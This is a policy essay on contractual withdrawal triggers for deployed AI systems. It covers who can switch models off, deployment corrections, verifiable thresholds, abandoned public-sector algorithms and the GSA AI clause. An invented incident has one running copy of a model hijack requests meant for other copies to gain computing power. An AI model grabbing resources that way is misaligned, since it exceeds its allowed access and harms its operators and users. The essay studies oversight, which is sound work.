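# Contractual withdrawal triggers for deployed AI systems

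## What a withdrawal trigger is and what it has to do

A withdrawal trigger is a condition, agreed before an AI model is deployed, that requires or permits someone to take the model out of service. Lawyers who draft contracts for AI systems often call it a circuit breaker. The idea is older than AI. Nuclear reactors, stock exchanges and lifts all have mechanisms that stop them when something goes wrong. An AI model is harder to stop this way, partly because no single measurement shows that it is misbehaving, and partly because the organisation that notices the problem often cannot switch the model off.

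Suppose an insurer buys an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) to handle claims. The contract might contain this clause:

> Each week an outside auditor checks a random sample of 400 of the agent's completed tasks. If the agent took an unauthorized action in more than four of them, the insurer's head of claims must suspend the agent, and the vendor must cut the agent's access to live accounts within two hours of the order. The agent returns only when the vendor has explained the cause and the auditor has found no unauthorized actions in 1,000 test tasks.

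The indicator is the quantity that someone watches, here the share of audited tasks with an unauthorised action. The threshold is the value that sets the trigger off, here anything above four in 400. The auditor measures and the head of claims decides, because the manager whose department saves money with the agent should not also do the counting. The action is narrow, removing only the agent's access to live accounts, and has a deadline of two hours. Because the audit is weekly, however, a fault that starts just after one sample may run for days before anyone gives the order. The last sentence is the restart condition, without which a suspension tends to end when the pressure to restore the service becomes strong enough.

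The word "must" makes this trigger a duty. If the clause said "may", the head of claims would only have an option, which is much weaker. The parties can equally negotiate who makes the decision. The Society for Computers & Law's *Artificial Intelligence Contractual Clauses* (2023), a set of sample clauses for contracts under English law, has two versions of a circuit-breaker clause. One lets the supplier stop the system whenever it reasonably thinks this is necessary, without paying compensation. The other requires the supplier to build in a circuit breaker that works immediately on the customer's instructions.

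A full clause also has to settle who pays during the stop and who is liable for the damage. *AI Circuit Breakers in Legal Contracts* (National Law Review, 2025) includes both items in its drafting list. It explains that a special clause is useful because ordinary rights to suspend or terminate a service seldom make clear what each side may do when an AI system starts to behave badly. A contract with several triggers would list them in an annex, the trigger schedule.

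### Suspension, termination, rollback and recall

"Withdrawal" can mean suspension or termination. Suspension is a temporary stop that leaves the contract in force. Termination ends the contract, either for cause, after a breach, or for convenience, with no reason needed. Termination for cause often comes with a cure period, during which the party at fault may fix the problem, so it is poorly suited to emergencies. The *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)* from the Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency has separate clauses for the circuit breaker, the cure plan, termination for convenience and termination for fault.

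Rollback replaces the current version of a model with an earlier one. It works only if somebody has kept the earlier version running or ready to run, and that version does not share the fault. Recall takes a model away from all its users, so a single customer can suspend or terminate but cannot recall.

Responses to real incidents vary in the same way. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) sorts the responses described in 6,893 incident entries, each represented by one media article. It has separate categories for disabling a system or feature, limiting its use in some place or sector, taking it off the market, and restoring service afterwards. When the Italian data protection authority acted against OpenAI in 2023, for example, the company limited ChatGPT's use rather than recalling it, blocking it in Italy and leaving it running elsewhere.

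### Who can switch off what

Two or three other companies may stand between the company that trains a model and the people whose claims it decides. The developer trains the model and usually controls its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The vendor sells the service to the customer. It may be the developer, a cloud company that rents out models, or an integrator that builds a product around another company's model.

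| Party | Can switch off by itself | Depends on others for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Access through its own interface, for one user or for all | Copies that run on a cloud company's or a government's machines |
| Cloud company | The machines and accounts on which it runs the model | Copies that run elsewhere; repair of the model |
| Integrator | The link between its product and the model | An earlier version of the model, if it wants to roll back |
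| Customer | Its own staff's access; the agent's passwords and permissions | Any other customer's use; repair of the model |
| Affected public | Nothing | A complaint, a regulator or a court |

Amazon's service for renting models keeps each developer's models in a separate deployment account. Developers cannot get into those accounts, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. They also may not see what their models are doing there, although some models are available only to customers who let Amazon share usage data with the developer, according to AWS's *Data retention*.

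The Pentagon had designated Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a supply chain risk. In the lawsuit that followed, Anthropic told a US appeals court in April 2026 that it had no "kill switch" and no view of its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). Even an update would need approval from the government and its cloud provider, according to an earlier court statement quoted in AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). Anthropic had a strong incentive to stress its lack of control in that case, but its account is consistent with Amazon's description of its own hosting.

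A clause that obliges "the vendor" to stop a model within two hours may bind a company that cannot do it. The customer can partly protect itself by controlling what the agent can access. An insurer that controls the agent's passwords, for example, can keep the agent out of live accounts whatever the insurer's suppliers do. It still needs the developer for rollback or repair, and an integrator can promise those only if its own contract with the developer provides for them. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* explains that the US General Services Administration's draft clause deals with this by making the contractor answerable for the developer's compliance.

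### An early statement: deployment corrections

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, gave an early and detailed account of how a developer might withdraw a model after release. Their starting point is that testing before release will miss some dangers, and that users keep finding ways to make a released model more capable. They therefore want developers to have a range of measures ready, which they sort into five groups:

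1. User-based restrictions block particular people or groups, or keep access open only for those on an approved list.
2. Access frequency limits cap the number of prompts, users or applications.
3. Capability or feature restrictions filter dangerous outputs, shorten the text a model can take in at once, or reduce how far it may act alone.
4. Use case restrictions forbid high-stakes applications or cut the model off from tools such as web browsing.
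5. Shutdown runs from removing the model from the market to cutting the power and destroying the model.

A developer can combine these options, for example by keeping emergency services connected and moving everyone else to last year's model. The range of options also matters for contracts, because a party whose only option is a total shutdown will hesitate to use it.

The process around these measures has four stages. In preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds, decides who has authority and agrees with its customers on fallbacks, which are the models, software or human procedures that replace a withdrawn model. In monitoring and analysis, it watches the indicators and separates real incidents from false alarms. In execution, it contains the damage, looks for the root cause and moves critical customers to their fallbacks. Recovery and follow-up covers the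 repair, outside testing, the decision to restart and a review of what was missed. O'Brien and colleagues ask for an extremely high bar before a model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure returns to service, and they accept that some models should never return.

One invented incident shows how much a trigger's wording can matter. Between one and two in the morning, about 15% of a model's answers stop matching the questions, because one running copy of the model has hijacked requests meant for other copies to gain computing power. The developer has set a limit of 3% on answers that users mark as unsatisfactory, and crossing it closes the service to all but a few essential customers. But only about one bad answer in ten reaches a person who can mark it; the rest go straight into other software. As a share of all answers, marked answers are therefore at most 1.5% in the first hour,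 and they reach 3% only an hour later, when the fault has spread to 30% of answers. As a share of the answers that people see, they are probably near 15% from the start. The scenario doesn't specify which share the limit refers to, and in a contract that omission could let the misbehaviour continue for an extra hour. The scenario is more careful about who has authority to act. By five o'clock the chief executive is still asleep, and the playbook allows the leader of the night team to shut the model down completely.

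O'Brien and colleagues also want developers' contracts with downstream users to explicitly permit these corrections, and they want developers to require customers in critical fields to have fallbacks. Uptime guarantees need an exception for emergencies, or the developer will be under pressure to restart a dangerous model. Partner companies that hold a copy of the weights should have to follow the developer's decision to withdraw. Nearly all of this advice protects the developer's freedom to act. A contractual trigger can also let a customer force an unwilling developer to withdraw a model, but the advice offers little help with that. The framework also assumes that someone still controls access, so it does not cover models whose weights anyone can download.

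Progress since then looks slow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a policy in which a developer promises to pause development when necessary and to remove a model from the market as a last resort. The policy does not specify exactly what would trigger either step. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says the field still lacks tested playbooks for revoking access and rolling back versions.

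### Observable is not enough

The wording of a withdrawal trigger matters mainly when the vendor disputes that the agent misbehaved. It must then allow a judge or arbitrator who was not there to establish that the threshold was crossed. Economists call a fact observable if the parties to a contract know it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to an outsider.

*Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Hart and Moore, 1988) centers on the distinction between what the parties can observe and what a court can verify. A buyer and a seller agree now to trade later. By the trading date, both know the good's value to the buyer, *v*, and its cost to the seller, *c*. A court knows neither number, though it can see whether they traded and what the buyer paid. If they did not trade, it cannot tell who was at fault. A clause reading "trade only if *v* exceeds *c*" is therefore unenforceable. The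 contract can set one price for trade and another for no trade, but the parties must renegotiate any more detailed terms at the trading date.

An AI contract that lets the customer stop paying if the model "behaves unsafely" has the same defect. The court can see that the insurer switched the agent off and withheld the fee, but not whether the agent was raiding accounts or the insurer had found a cheaper one. Even if both companies' engineers know which it was, the insurer will still have to bargain over a right it thought it already had. A threshold such as "more than four of 400 sampled tasks, as recorded by the auditor" gives the court something to check. The Society for Computers & Law likewise recommends measurable benchmarks, and notes that a party typically needs records to prove a breach. Its adjudication scheme takes three months. A customer with an agent that is out of control cannot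 wait that long, so the trigger has to be clear enough for the parties to act on it before they resolve any dispute.

Klein (2013) recalls in *Hart on Incomplete Contracts* that critics of the incomplete-contracts theory behind this, including Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, thought its failure to explain why contracts are incomplete was a major weakness. Maskin and Tirole write in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* that most papers using the theory simply point to the costs of foreseeing events, writing them into a contract and having a court enforce it. They argue that parties who can foresee the possible payoffs, even if not the events behind them, can often design a procedure that makes each side reveal what it knows. They are right in principle, but these procedures are intricate and few procurement departments would sign one. Giving an agreed auditor access to the logs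 is a cruder way to make an observable fact verifiable.

It has a price, though. What an auditor can count is usually narrower than what the customer fears.

### Four tests

A trigger can be enforceable and still useless. Whether it works as a safety control depends on whether it detects the harm, does so in time, avoids too many false alarms, and leads someone to act. It need not do any of these perfectly, because it is one layer of defence among several. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recommends this layered approach so that safety does not depend entirely on any single measure.

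*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes criteria for raising AI incidents to international level and tests them on ten incidents. The criteria worked well for detecting sudden, severe events with a clear cause, but less well for harm that builds up from many small pieces. In one case, users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 sexualised fake images an hour at the peak, without the consent of the people shown. Each image might score two or three on a five-point severity scale, but the criteria required a four. The case qualified only because the framework allowed related incidents to be counted together. Gomez and colleagues trace such failures to the groundwork a threshold depends on, because no number is useful until somebody holds the data and the parties have defined the harm.

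A trigger also has to act quickly enough to limit the damage. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in less than an hour, and O'Brien and colleagues use this example to argue that some corrections have to be automatic. The insurer's weekly audit would find a fault like that only after the damage was done, though it might work well enough for an agent whose work slowly becomes careless.

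If the trigger fires when the model is behaving acceptably, the customer loses a service it needed and staff learn to ignore the next alert. Lower thresholds catch more real faults but also produce more of these false alarms, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest matching the threshold to the response, with a low threshold for filtering outputs and a high one for shutdown.

When a trigger is met, someone has to withdraw the system. Withdrawal costs the developer money, damages its reputation, and may send its customers to a less cautious competitor. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, but hardly anyone had yet built anything on either. Open refusal to withdraw seems rare. Of some 24,000 labels that Popchanovska and colleagues applied, 288 were for denial or avoidance. But press reports are a poor guide here, because a company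 that quietly leaves a faulty system running may never make the news. The insurer also has reasons to ignore failures. If it has let its claims handlers go, the head of claims will have nobody to give the work to when the auditor finds a fifth bad task.

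## Why public bodies have stopped using algorithms

Governments have often faced the same choice as the insurer's head of claims, and their decisions leave more of a public record than a company's would. Agencies have dropped software that assessed benefit claims, scored families for risk to their children or directed police patrols. Most of this software was far simpler than a frontier model, and some of it just applied hand-written rules or compared databases. But the officials deciding whether to switch it off worked under pressures that a buyer of AI agents would recognise, including tight budgets, case backlogs and, eventually, criticism.

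### Sixty-one cancelled systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 cases in which governments paused or cancelled an automated decision system, meaning software that helps or replaces a human decision-maker. Its research team asked researchers and campaigners in several countries for examples during 2020, then searched press reports, government documents and websites for more. Thirty-three cases were in North America, 10 in the United Kingdom, 11 in the rest of Europe and seven in Australia and New Zealand. Policing and justice account for 32, and welfare benefits and benefit fraud for another 12.

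Agencies had put the system into use in only 31 of these cases. In another nine they had piloted it, and in three it never got past development. The remaining 18 are bans or moratoriums that came before any known use, many of them on facial recognition.

Redden and colleagues recorded every factor that played a part in a decision, so the counts add up to 147 rather than 61.

| Factor in the decision | Cases |
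|---|---|
| The agency's own doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical press investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| The government's concerns about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| The company stopped offering the system | 3 |

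Doubts about effectiveness rank first among the reasons, which is mildly encouraging for anyone writing a withdrawal trigger, because an agency can measure effectiveness. But agencies seldom seem to have developed those doubts without outside pressure. Of the 31 systems already in use, 17 had attracted critical press coverage, and in 18 a government review or a legal challenge contributed to the end. The 19 cases of "legal action" include nine in which city councils passed ordinances against facial recognition or predictive policing. The other ten were legal challenges, of which eight succeeded and one was still pending. In the last, the government gave up the system before the judicial review.

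Of the cases here, the three corporate withdrawals most resemble a recall. Canada's privacy authorities had already opened a joint investigation into Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition to police forces, when the company told them in 2020 that it would stop offering the service in the country.

These figures have a serious selection problem. Redden and colleagues found many of their cases through press reports, which helps explain why the press features in so many of them. They would probably have missed a system that an agency quietly let lapse at the end of a contract. More importantly, the figures exclude systems that should have been stopped but weren't. Most of the governments in the study publish no register of the algorithms they use, so nobody knows how many systems the 61 came from. We therefore can't use the counts to estimate how likely a failing system is to be withdrawn,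 or to judge whether a lawsuit works better than an internal review.

### What makes abandonment faster or slower

Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, partly filled the gap by including failed campaigns. They studied 40 algorithms that critics wanted stopped, in the public and private sectors. By the time of writing, 24 had been dropped by at least one organisation and the other 16 were still in use. Johnson and colleagues drew the cases from research articles, three incident databases and conversations with experts, and kept those with enough documentation to build a timeline.

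They describe six phases, which can overlap or repeat. In *discovery*, outsiders learn that a system exists or that it does harm. In *diagnosis*, they gather evidence, for example by testing the system on simulated cases or requesting documents under public-records laws. In *dissemination*, they seek publicity. *Dialogue* begins when the owner responds, sometimes with a denial that it later retracts. The *decision* is whether to repair, keep or abandon the system. The last phase is the system's *death*, which includes anything the owner does for the people it harmed.

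A withdrawal trigger is an attempt to do most of this work in advance. In the insurer's contract, the auditor's weekly sample replaces discovery and diagnosis, and the head of claims must act without waiting for press coverage.

Johnson and colleagues found seven differences between systems that were withdrawn quickly and those that were withdrawn slowly. Consumer products were withdrawn sooner than systems that officials used on people who didn't know about them. Stand-alone products such as chatbots were easier to drop than software on which other processes depended. Withdrawal was also faster when the owner had given public notice of the system, when outsiders could test it, and when criticism of it was visible. An explicit ban took much less time than a lawsuit under older laws. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home-care budgets, and their lawyers worked 2,000 hours and spent more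 than $40,000 on experts to get a settlement.

The remaining difference is why the owner wanted the system. If a state buys an algorithm to reduce its spending on care, it may see large cuts in care as a success. It is then unlikely to volunteer a withdrawal trigger based on the size of the cuts.

These findings come from a careful reading of 40 hand-picked case histories, and the factors are hard to separate. A public chatbot, for example, is visible, easy to test and seldom essential, so nobody can tell from these cases which of the three leads to its withdrawal. A contract can give an auditor access and require the vendor to publish results, but it does much less about dependence on the system, which mattered in Arkansas. When an algorithm there sharply cut the hours of home care that disabled people received, one of them wrote to ask the state to turn it off and return to human assessments.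 That took three years and a court ruling, and officials then had to hurriedly find another way to allocate care. The state paid $460,000 to three plaintiffs. The outside organisation that had developed the algorithm paid nothing, and hundreds of other people with similar cuts received no compensation.

In most cases where an algorithm had been in use, its owner left its past decisions in place without reviewing them. Britain's exam boards were an exception. After protests, they withdrew every grade an algorithm had assigned and used teachers' assessments instead. One customer's withdrawal also did little to protect other customers. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will happen, the company that made it renamed itself Geolitica and kept selling to other cities.

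### From warning to withdrawal

The table below shows seven public-sector cases. Redden and colleagues' list of case studies gives only the years in which each system ran. A dash marks the two cases for which the list has no early-warning date.

| System | Began | Early warning | Ended | Delay | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | 2016 | Reviews, press reports and lawsuits while it ran | 2019 | Years | Legal challenge |
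| MiDAS, Michigan | 2013 | Reviews, press reports and lawsuits while it ran | 2015 | Up to 2 years | Federal pressure and a federal lawsuit |
| SyRI, Netherlands | 2014 | – | 2020 | – | Court ruling |
| Rapid Safety Feedback, Illinois | 2015 | – | 2017 | – | The agency's own decision |
| Child-welfare tool, Oregon | About 2018 | Associated Press story, 2022 | 2022 | 2 weeks to the decision | The agency, after the story and a senator's questions |
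| Smart Check, Amsterdam | 2023 (live pilot) | Letter from an advisory council, March 2022 | November 2023 | 20 months | The city official in charge of social affairs |
| MyCity chatbot, New York | September 2023 | Journalists' tests, by 2 April 2024 | By 4 February 2026 | 22 months | A new mayor looking for savings |

The delays are not strictly comparable because they start from different kinds of events. Oregon's two weeks start from a national news story, when its tool for predicting the risk of child maltreatment had already been in a pilot for four years. Amsterdam's 20 months start from an objection in principle, made before the system had been used on a live case.

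Robodebt and MiDAS are the worst of the seven. Robodebt automatically matched records to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits, and sent out thousands of incorrect debt notices over nearly four years. MiDAS looked for fraud in unemployment claims and falsely accused 40,000 people, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Some of the people accused by the two systems lost their homes or went bankrupt. In both cases, the accused had to prove their innocence, and the agency kept the system running even though people inside and outside government had pointed out its errors. Michigan passed a law in 2017 requiring humans to do the fraud assessments.

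SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a Dutch government system for finding welfare fraud. A court ended it in 2020 because it violated the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights. An Illinois tool estimated how likely a child was to come to serious harm. Redden and colleagues cite a news report that the state's child welfare department gave it up because it was prone to error and gave staff predictions containing stark words such as "death".

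In Oregon, Senator Ron Wyden contacted the Department of Human Services about racial bias as soon as the Associated Press story came out. The department had monitored the tool for four years, but dropped it after two weeks of outside attention. It may have had other reasons, but the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence.

### A chatbot that gave illegal advice

New York's MyCity chatbot is the closest of the seven to the products that agencies buy now. The city launched it on Microsoft's cloud platform in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. Journalists who tested it in early 2024 got wrong answers, including that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage. The evidence was public by 2 April, when The Markup published *Malfunctioning NYC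 AI chatbot still active* (2024), and the chatbot was still answering questions.

The city had given little thought to stopping use of its chatbot. The co-founder of a company that worked on it recalled that the question in every conversation with the small-business commissioner was "How do we get to yes?" Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems, and officials added disclaimers and seem to have narrowed the questions the bot would take. NYU's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* quotes NYU researcher Julia Stoyanovich, who called the decision to leave it online "reckless and irresponsible".

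Nearly two years later, the city's auditors and the agency that ran the bot disagreed about how often it was right. The agency put its accuracy above 95%. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) explains that the agency had divided by the number of prompts it had recorded, not by the number of questions people had asked. Dividing by the number of questions gave an accuracy between 84.8% and 92.7% in August 2025. If the city had promised to suspend the bot whenever accuracy fell below 90%, the auditors' calculation would have required suspension and the agency's would not.

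The auditors and the agency also disagreed about user feedback. In July and August 2025 people asked the bot more than 2,200 questions and left 70 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, 50 of them negative. The auditors used the negative share of ratings, 71%, while the agency preferred a figure close to the negative ratings as a share of all questions, about 2.3%. Neither is a good estimate of the error rate, since annoyed users are probably more likely to leave a rating and silent ones are not necessarily satisfied. A random sample of answers, checked by somebody outside the agency, would have settled the matter at modest cost.

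The agency told the auditors that it had no plans to take the bot out of beta testing. If a test has no end date or pass mark, an agency can easily keep a faulty product in testing, because no result counts as failure.

The city finally removed the bot for budget reasons. Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Adams as mayor, was looking for savings to help close a $12 billion gap, and a member of his transition team had read the journalists' reports. Mamdani called the bot "functionally unusable" and said it was costing around half a million dollars, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). By 4 February 2026, the city had taken it down and posted a notice that the beta test had ended. The case is consistent with wider research. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) reviewed academic and industry literature, a database of incidents and a survey of practitioners,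 and concluded that organisations often abandon AI systems for reasons that have little to do with ethics, such as cost or a change of priorities.

Governments can act much faster. The US government launched a chatbot on America.gov on 29 September 2026, and it initially contradicted some of President Trump's false claims, including the claim that he won the 2020 election. Within two days, The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reported that the chatbot had stopped answering some political questions, though it still corrected him on others. The change led to speculation that the administration had interfered. Whatever the reason, somebody restricted the chatbot, and the answers it stopped giving had been accurate. The wrong answers New York's chatbot gave about tips and tenants embarrassed City Hall, but evidently not enough to prompt such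 a quick response.

An agency has to know that it is using a model before it can withdraw it. West Midlands Police in England helped to get supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv banned from a match in Birmingham in November 2025. Its evidence included an earlier match against West Ham that had never taken place. For months the force blamed faulty searches of social media, and its chief constable told MPs "We do not use AI", according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. In January 2026 he apologised and told MPs that the invented match had come from Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose assistant, according to The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026). The force then suspended the tool, according to OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026). A schedule of withdrawal triggers for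 Copilot would have been of little use while the chief constable believed that the force did not use AI. Redden and colleagues recommend public registers of algorithms mainly to inform citizens, but an agency's own managers may need a register just as much.

### Amsterdam's pilot with criteria set in advance

Smart Check is the only case in the table where officials wrote down beforehand what the system had to achieve. Amsterdam began designing it in 2019 to select welfare applications for closer review. It gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics and referred anyone who scored above 0.56 to an investigator. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find a real problem in a higher share of them. It also wanted the system to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to perform better than caseworkers.

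The Participation Council, a committee that represents benefit recipients, asked the city to drop the plan in March 2022. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city carried on, and in May its own tests showed that the model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones.

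Amsterdam had to decide what counted as bias before it could say whether its welfare fraud model was biased. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on several measures, and which group fared worse depends on the measure.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
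| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of flagged applicants wrongly flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model was unfair to foreigners by the second measure, since they were about 30% more likely to face a needless investigation, but unfair to the Dutch by the third, since flags against Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. If the groups differ in the share of applications that need investigating, a model generally cannot be equal on all such measures at once. A contract that allowed withdrawal for "bias" would therefore give both sides a reasonable argument. Amsterdam chose the second measure, reasoning that the burden of wrongful investigations should fall evenly.

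The team then changed how much weight past cases had in the training data, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished. In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. (The Dutch Algorithm Register dates this pilot to April to July, and Lighthouse Reports to June to August.) The model increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged and Dutch applicants more likely than foreigners.

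The project manager wanted perhaps another 12 months to refine the model. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop. He later explained that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot with such biased results.

The criteria partly worked. With them, the city knew what to measure and could not easily explain away a bad result. But neither Lighthouse Reports nor the Pulitzer Center describes a number at which the city had to end the pilot. In its register entry, the city promised only to determine after the pilot whether the new way of working was better for residents. Amsterdam had indicators but no threshold for withdrawal, so the decision depended on a politician's judgement, and a different politician could have granted the 12 months on the same results.

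There was a case for continuing. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city could easily have reduced the excess investigations by raising the cut-off above 0.56, although the reversed bias was harder to explain. Stopping also sent applicants back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, thought the city had avoided that uncomfortable fact. He has a point, and the threshold for withdrawing any system should depend partly on how well the fallback performs. The city may have made that comparison harder. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, leaving nothing to compare it with, though the Pulitzer Center describes humans reviewing the same applications alongside it.

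Other circumstances made Smart Check unusually easy to stop. City staff had built it, so there was no vendor to compensate, and the caseworkers were still in place. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, which was too little to force it to continue.

### Which cases a written condition could have stopped

Neither Redden and colleagues' ten categories of reasons nor Johnson and colleagues' seven factors include a stopping condition agreed in advance. Smart Check is the only case in the table that comes close to having one.

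New York could have added a withdrawal trigger for its chatbot at almost no cost, because the agency already wrote a weekly report on the chatbot's accuracy. The agency still needed an agreed denominator for measuring accuracy, an outside checker, and a short list of questions with settled legal answers, such as whether a shop may refuse cash. The contract could then have required the chatbot's withdrawal if it got any of these questions wrong twice. The journalists' tests were much like this, and the chatbot would have failed within months of its launch, if not before.

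Robodebt and MiDAS also produced errors that anyone with the files could count. Each month, officials could have re-examined a random sample of debt notices or fraud findings rather than relying on appeals, which reveal only the errors that people have the time and nerve to contest. But the agencies kept using the systems after others had told them about the errors, so they would also have needed a duty to stop that someone outside the agency could enforce.

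A withdrawal trigger based on error rates would not have helped with SyRI, because the court objected to the invasion of privacy, and a more accurate system might have invaded privacy just as much. The trigger there would have to be an event, such as a formal objection from the data protection authority. In Oregon and Illinois, officials could have compared predictions with what later happened to the children, although Oregon, like Amsterdam, would have had to choose among measures of fairness.

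A simpler condition is a date on which somebody must justify keeping the system. In 2023 the Dutch police planned a quality review of all their algorithms, including a tool from 2014 that predicted who would become violent. They doubted its usefulness enough to withdraw it without doing the review, NL Times (2023) reported. Rotterdam stopped work on an improved model for choosing which benefit recipients to re-examine because it could not rule out bias, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Reexamining benefit recipients*. The German state of Baden-Württemberg asked outside reviewers to assess its predictive policing trial and then decided not to continue. In each case, those who wanted the system had to justify it, and nobody had to prove harm first. A review date looks useful and easy to add as a backstop to faster triggers, though these are only three examples and it would not catch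 a fault that appears the week after.

A contract with a private supplier can make it harder for a public body to stop using an algorithm. Indiana automated its welfare system, and thousands of people lost food stamps, health cover and other benefits. The system did not work as the supplier had promised, but the supplier still expected the state to honour the contract. The state and the supplier sued each other, and the litigation was long and expensive.

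## What existing contracts let each side do

A public body in Indiana's position would want a contract that let it stop using a failing system without a lawsuit. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies buy through, now has a standard clause for language models that provides much of this, clause 552.239-7001 of its acquisition regulation (GSAR). Under the version in force since 19 October 2026, the government can run its own benchmarks on a model, suspend the model's use at any time and, if it terminates the contract for cause, recover part of the cost of removing the model.

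It is a useful example because GSA rewrote it twice in public, changing many of the sentences that companies, lawyers and campaigners had objected to.

### From March to October

GSA circulated a first draft of the clause on its website for contractors in January 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026). The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), came out soon after the government's break with Anthropic, which Burr & Forman treats as part of the draft's background. Sheppard Mullin called it surprising in *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). GSA had attached the draft to a routine update of its Schedule contracts, from which agencies order standard products, so contractors had very little time to comment.

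On 17 June GSA opened a formal comment period on a much-revised draft with its notice *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The draft would have applied to all GSA contracts, not only the Schedules, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. GSA received more than 75 comments. At the end of September it issued the version that took effect in October, as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

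The October version is a class deviation, which GSA's staff use in place of the published regulation until formal rulemaking updates it. Koses (2026) explains in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* that new contracts must follow a deviation from its effective date, while contracting officers decide whether to add it to contracts already awarded. An agency that bought its chatbot in 2025 may therefore have none of these rights.

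The table compares what the three versions provide on suspension and removal.

| | March draft | June draft | October version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may suspend | The government | The government | The government |
| Ground | Performance issues | Performance issues | None needed |
| Notice before suspension | None | None | None |
| What ends the suspension | The issues are "satisfactorily addressed" | The same | No condition |
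| When the contractor owes decommissioning costs | Termination for breaching the "unbiased AI principles" | The same, if the contractor fails to fix the breach after written notice | Termination for cause |
| Limit on those costs | None | A percentage that the contracting officer fills in | 25% of the affected order |

Contractors seem to have worried less about the government's right to suspend than about their intellectual property. Alston & Bird sorts the public comments on the June draft into six main topics, which include data ownership, open-source models and the unbiased AI principles but not the right to suspend.

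### Tests that the vendor cannot see

The March draft let the government run automated tests on a contractor's model at any time and required the contractor to supply the tools. The tests would use the system "as deployed and configured for government users". This wording is useful because a vendor's demonstration can run on a different model version or leave out the agency's own instructions and documents. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, advises private buyers to try this kind of access during a pilot. The October version keeps the right to test, but the contractor now only has to make its best efforts to provide the tools.

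The contractor had no right to see the test, however. The government could withhold the questions, data and scoring method, and could choose whether to share the results.

If a vendor knows the test questions, it can train its model on them, and a good score is then weak evidence of how the model handles other questions. Keeping the test secret avoids this, but it also makes the result poor evidence in a dispute. New York's auditors could challenge the claim that the city's chatbot was more than 95% accurate only because they could find out which denominator the agency had used. A contractor that fails a secret benchmark cannot check the arithmetic or tell whether its model was at fault or the government's answer key was wrong.

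GSA made some concessions to contractors in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the government would have to disclose enough, under confidentiality protections, for the contractor to understand a finding against it and fix the problem. The trade association ACT (2026) went further, asking GSA to give contractors a high-level description of the benchmarks at signing and not to change it afterwards. This looks like a sensible compromise, because a vendor can know that an agency will test its chatbot on 500 questions about housing rules, and how the agency will mark the answers, without seeing the questions.

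The March draft also lacked a pass mark. The government could test for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chose, but no score required it to act. Amsterdam's welfare pilot had the same weakness, with indicators but no threshold for withdrawal.

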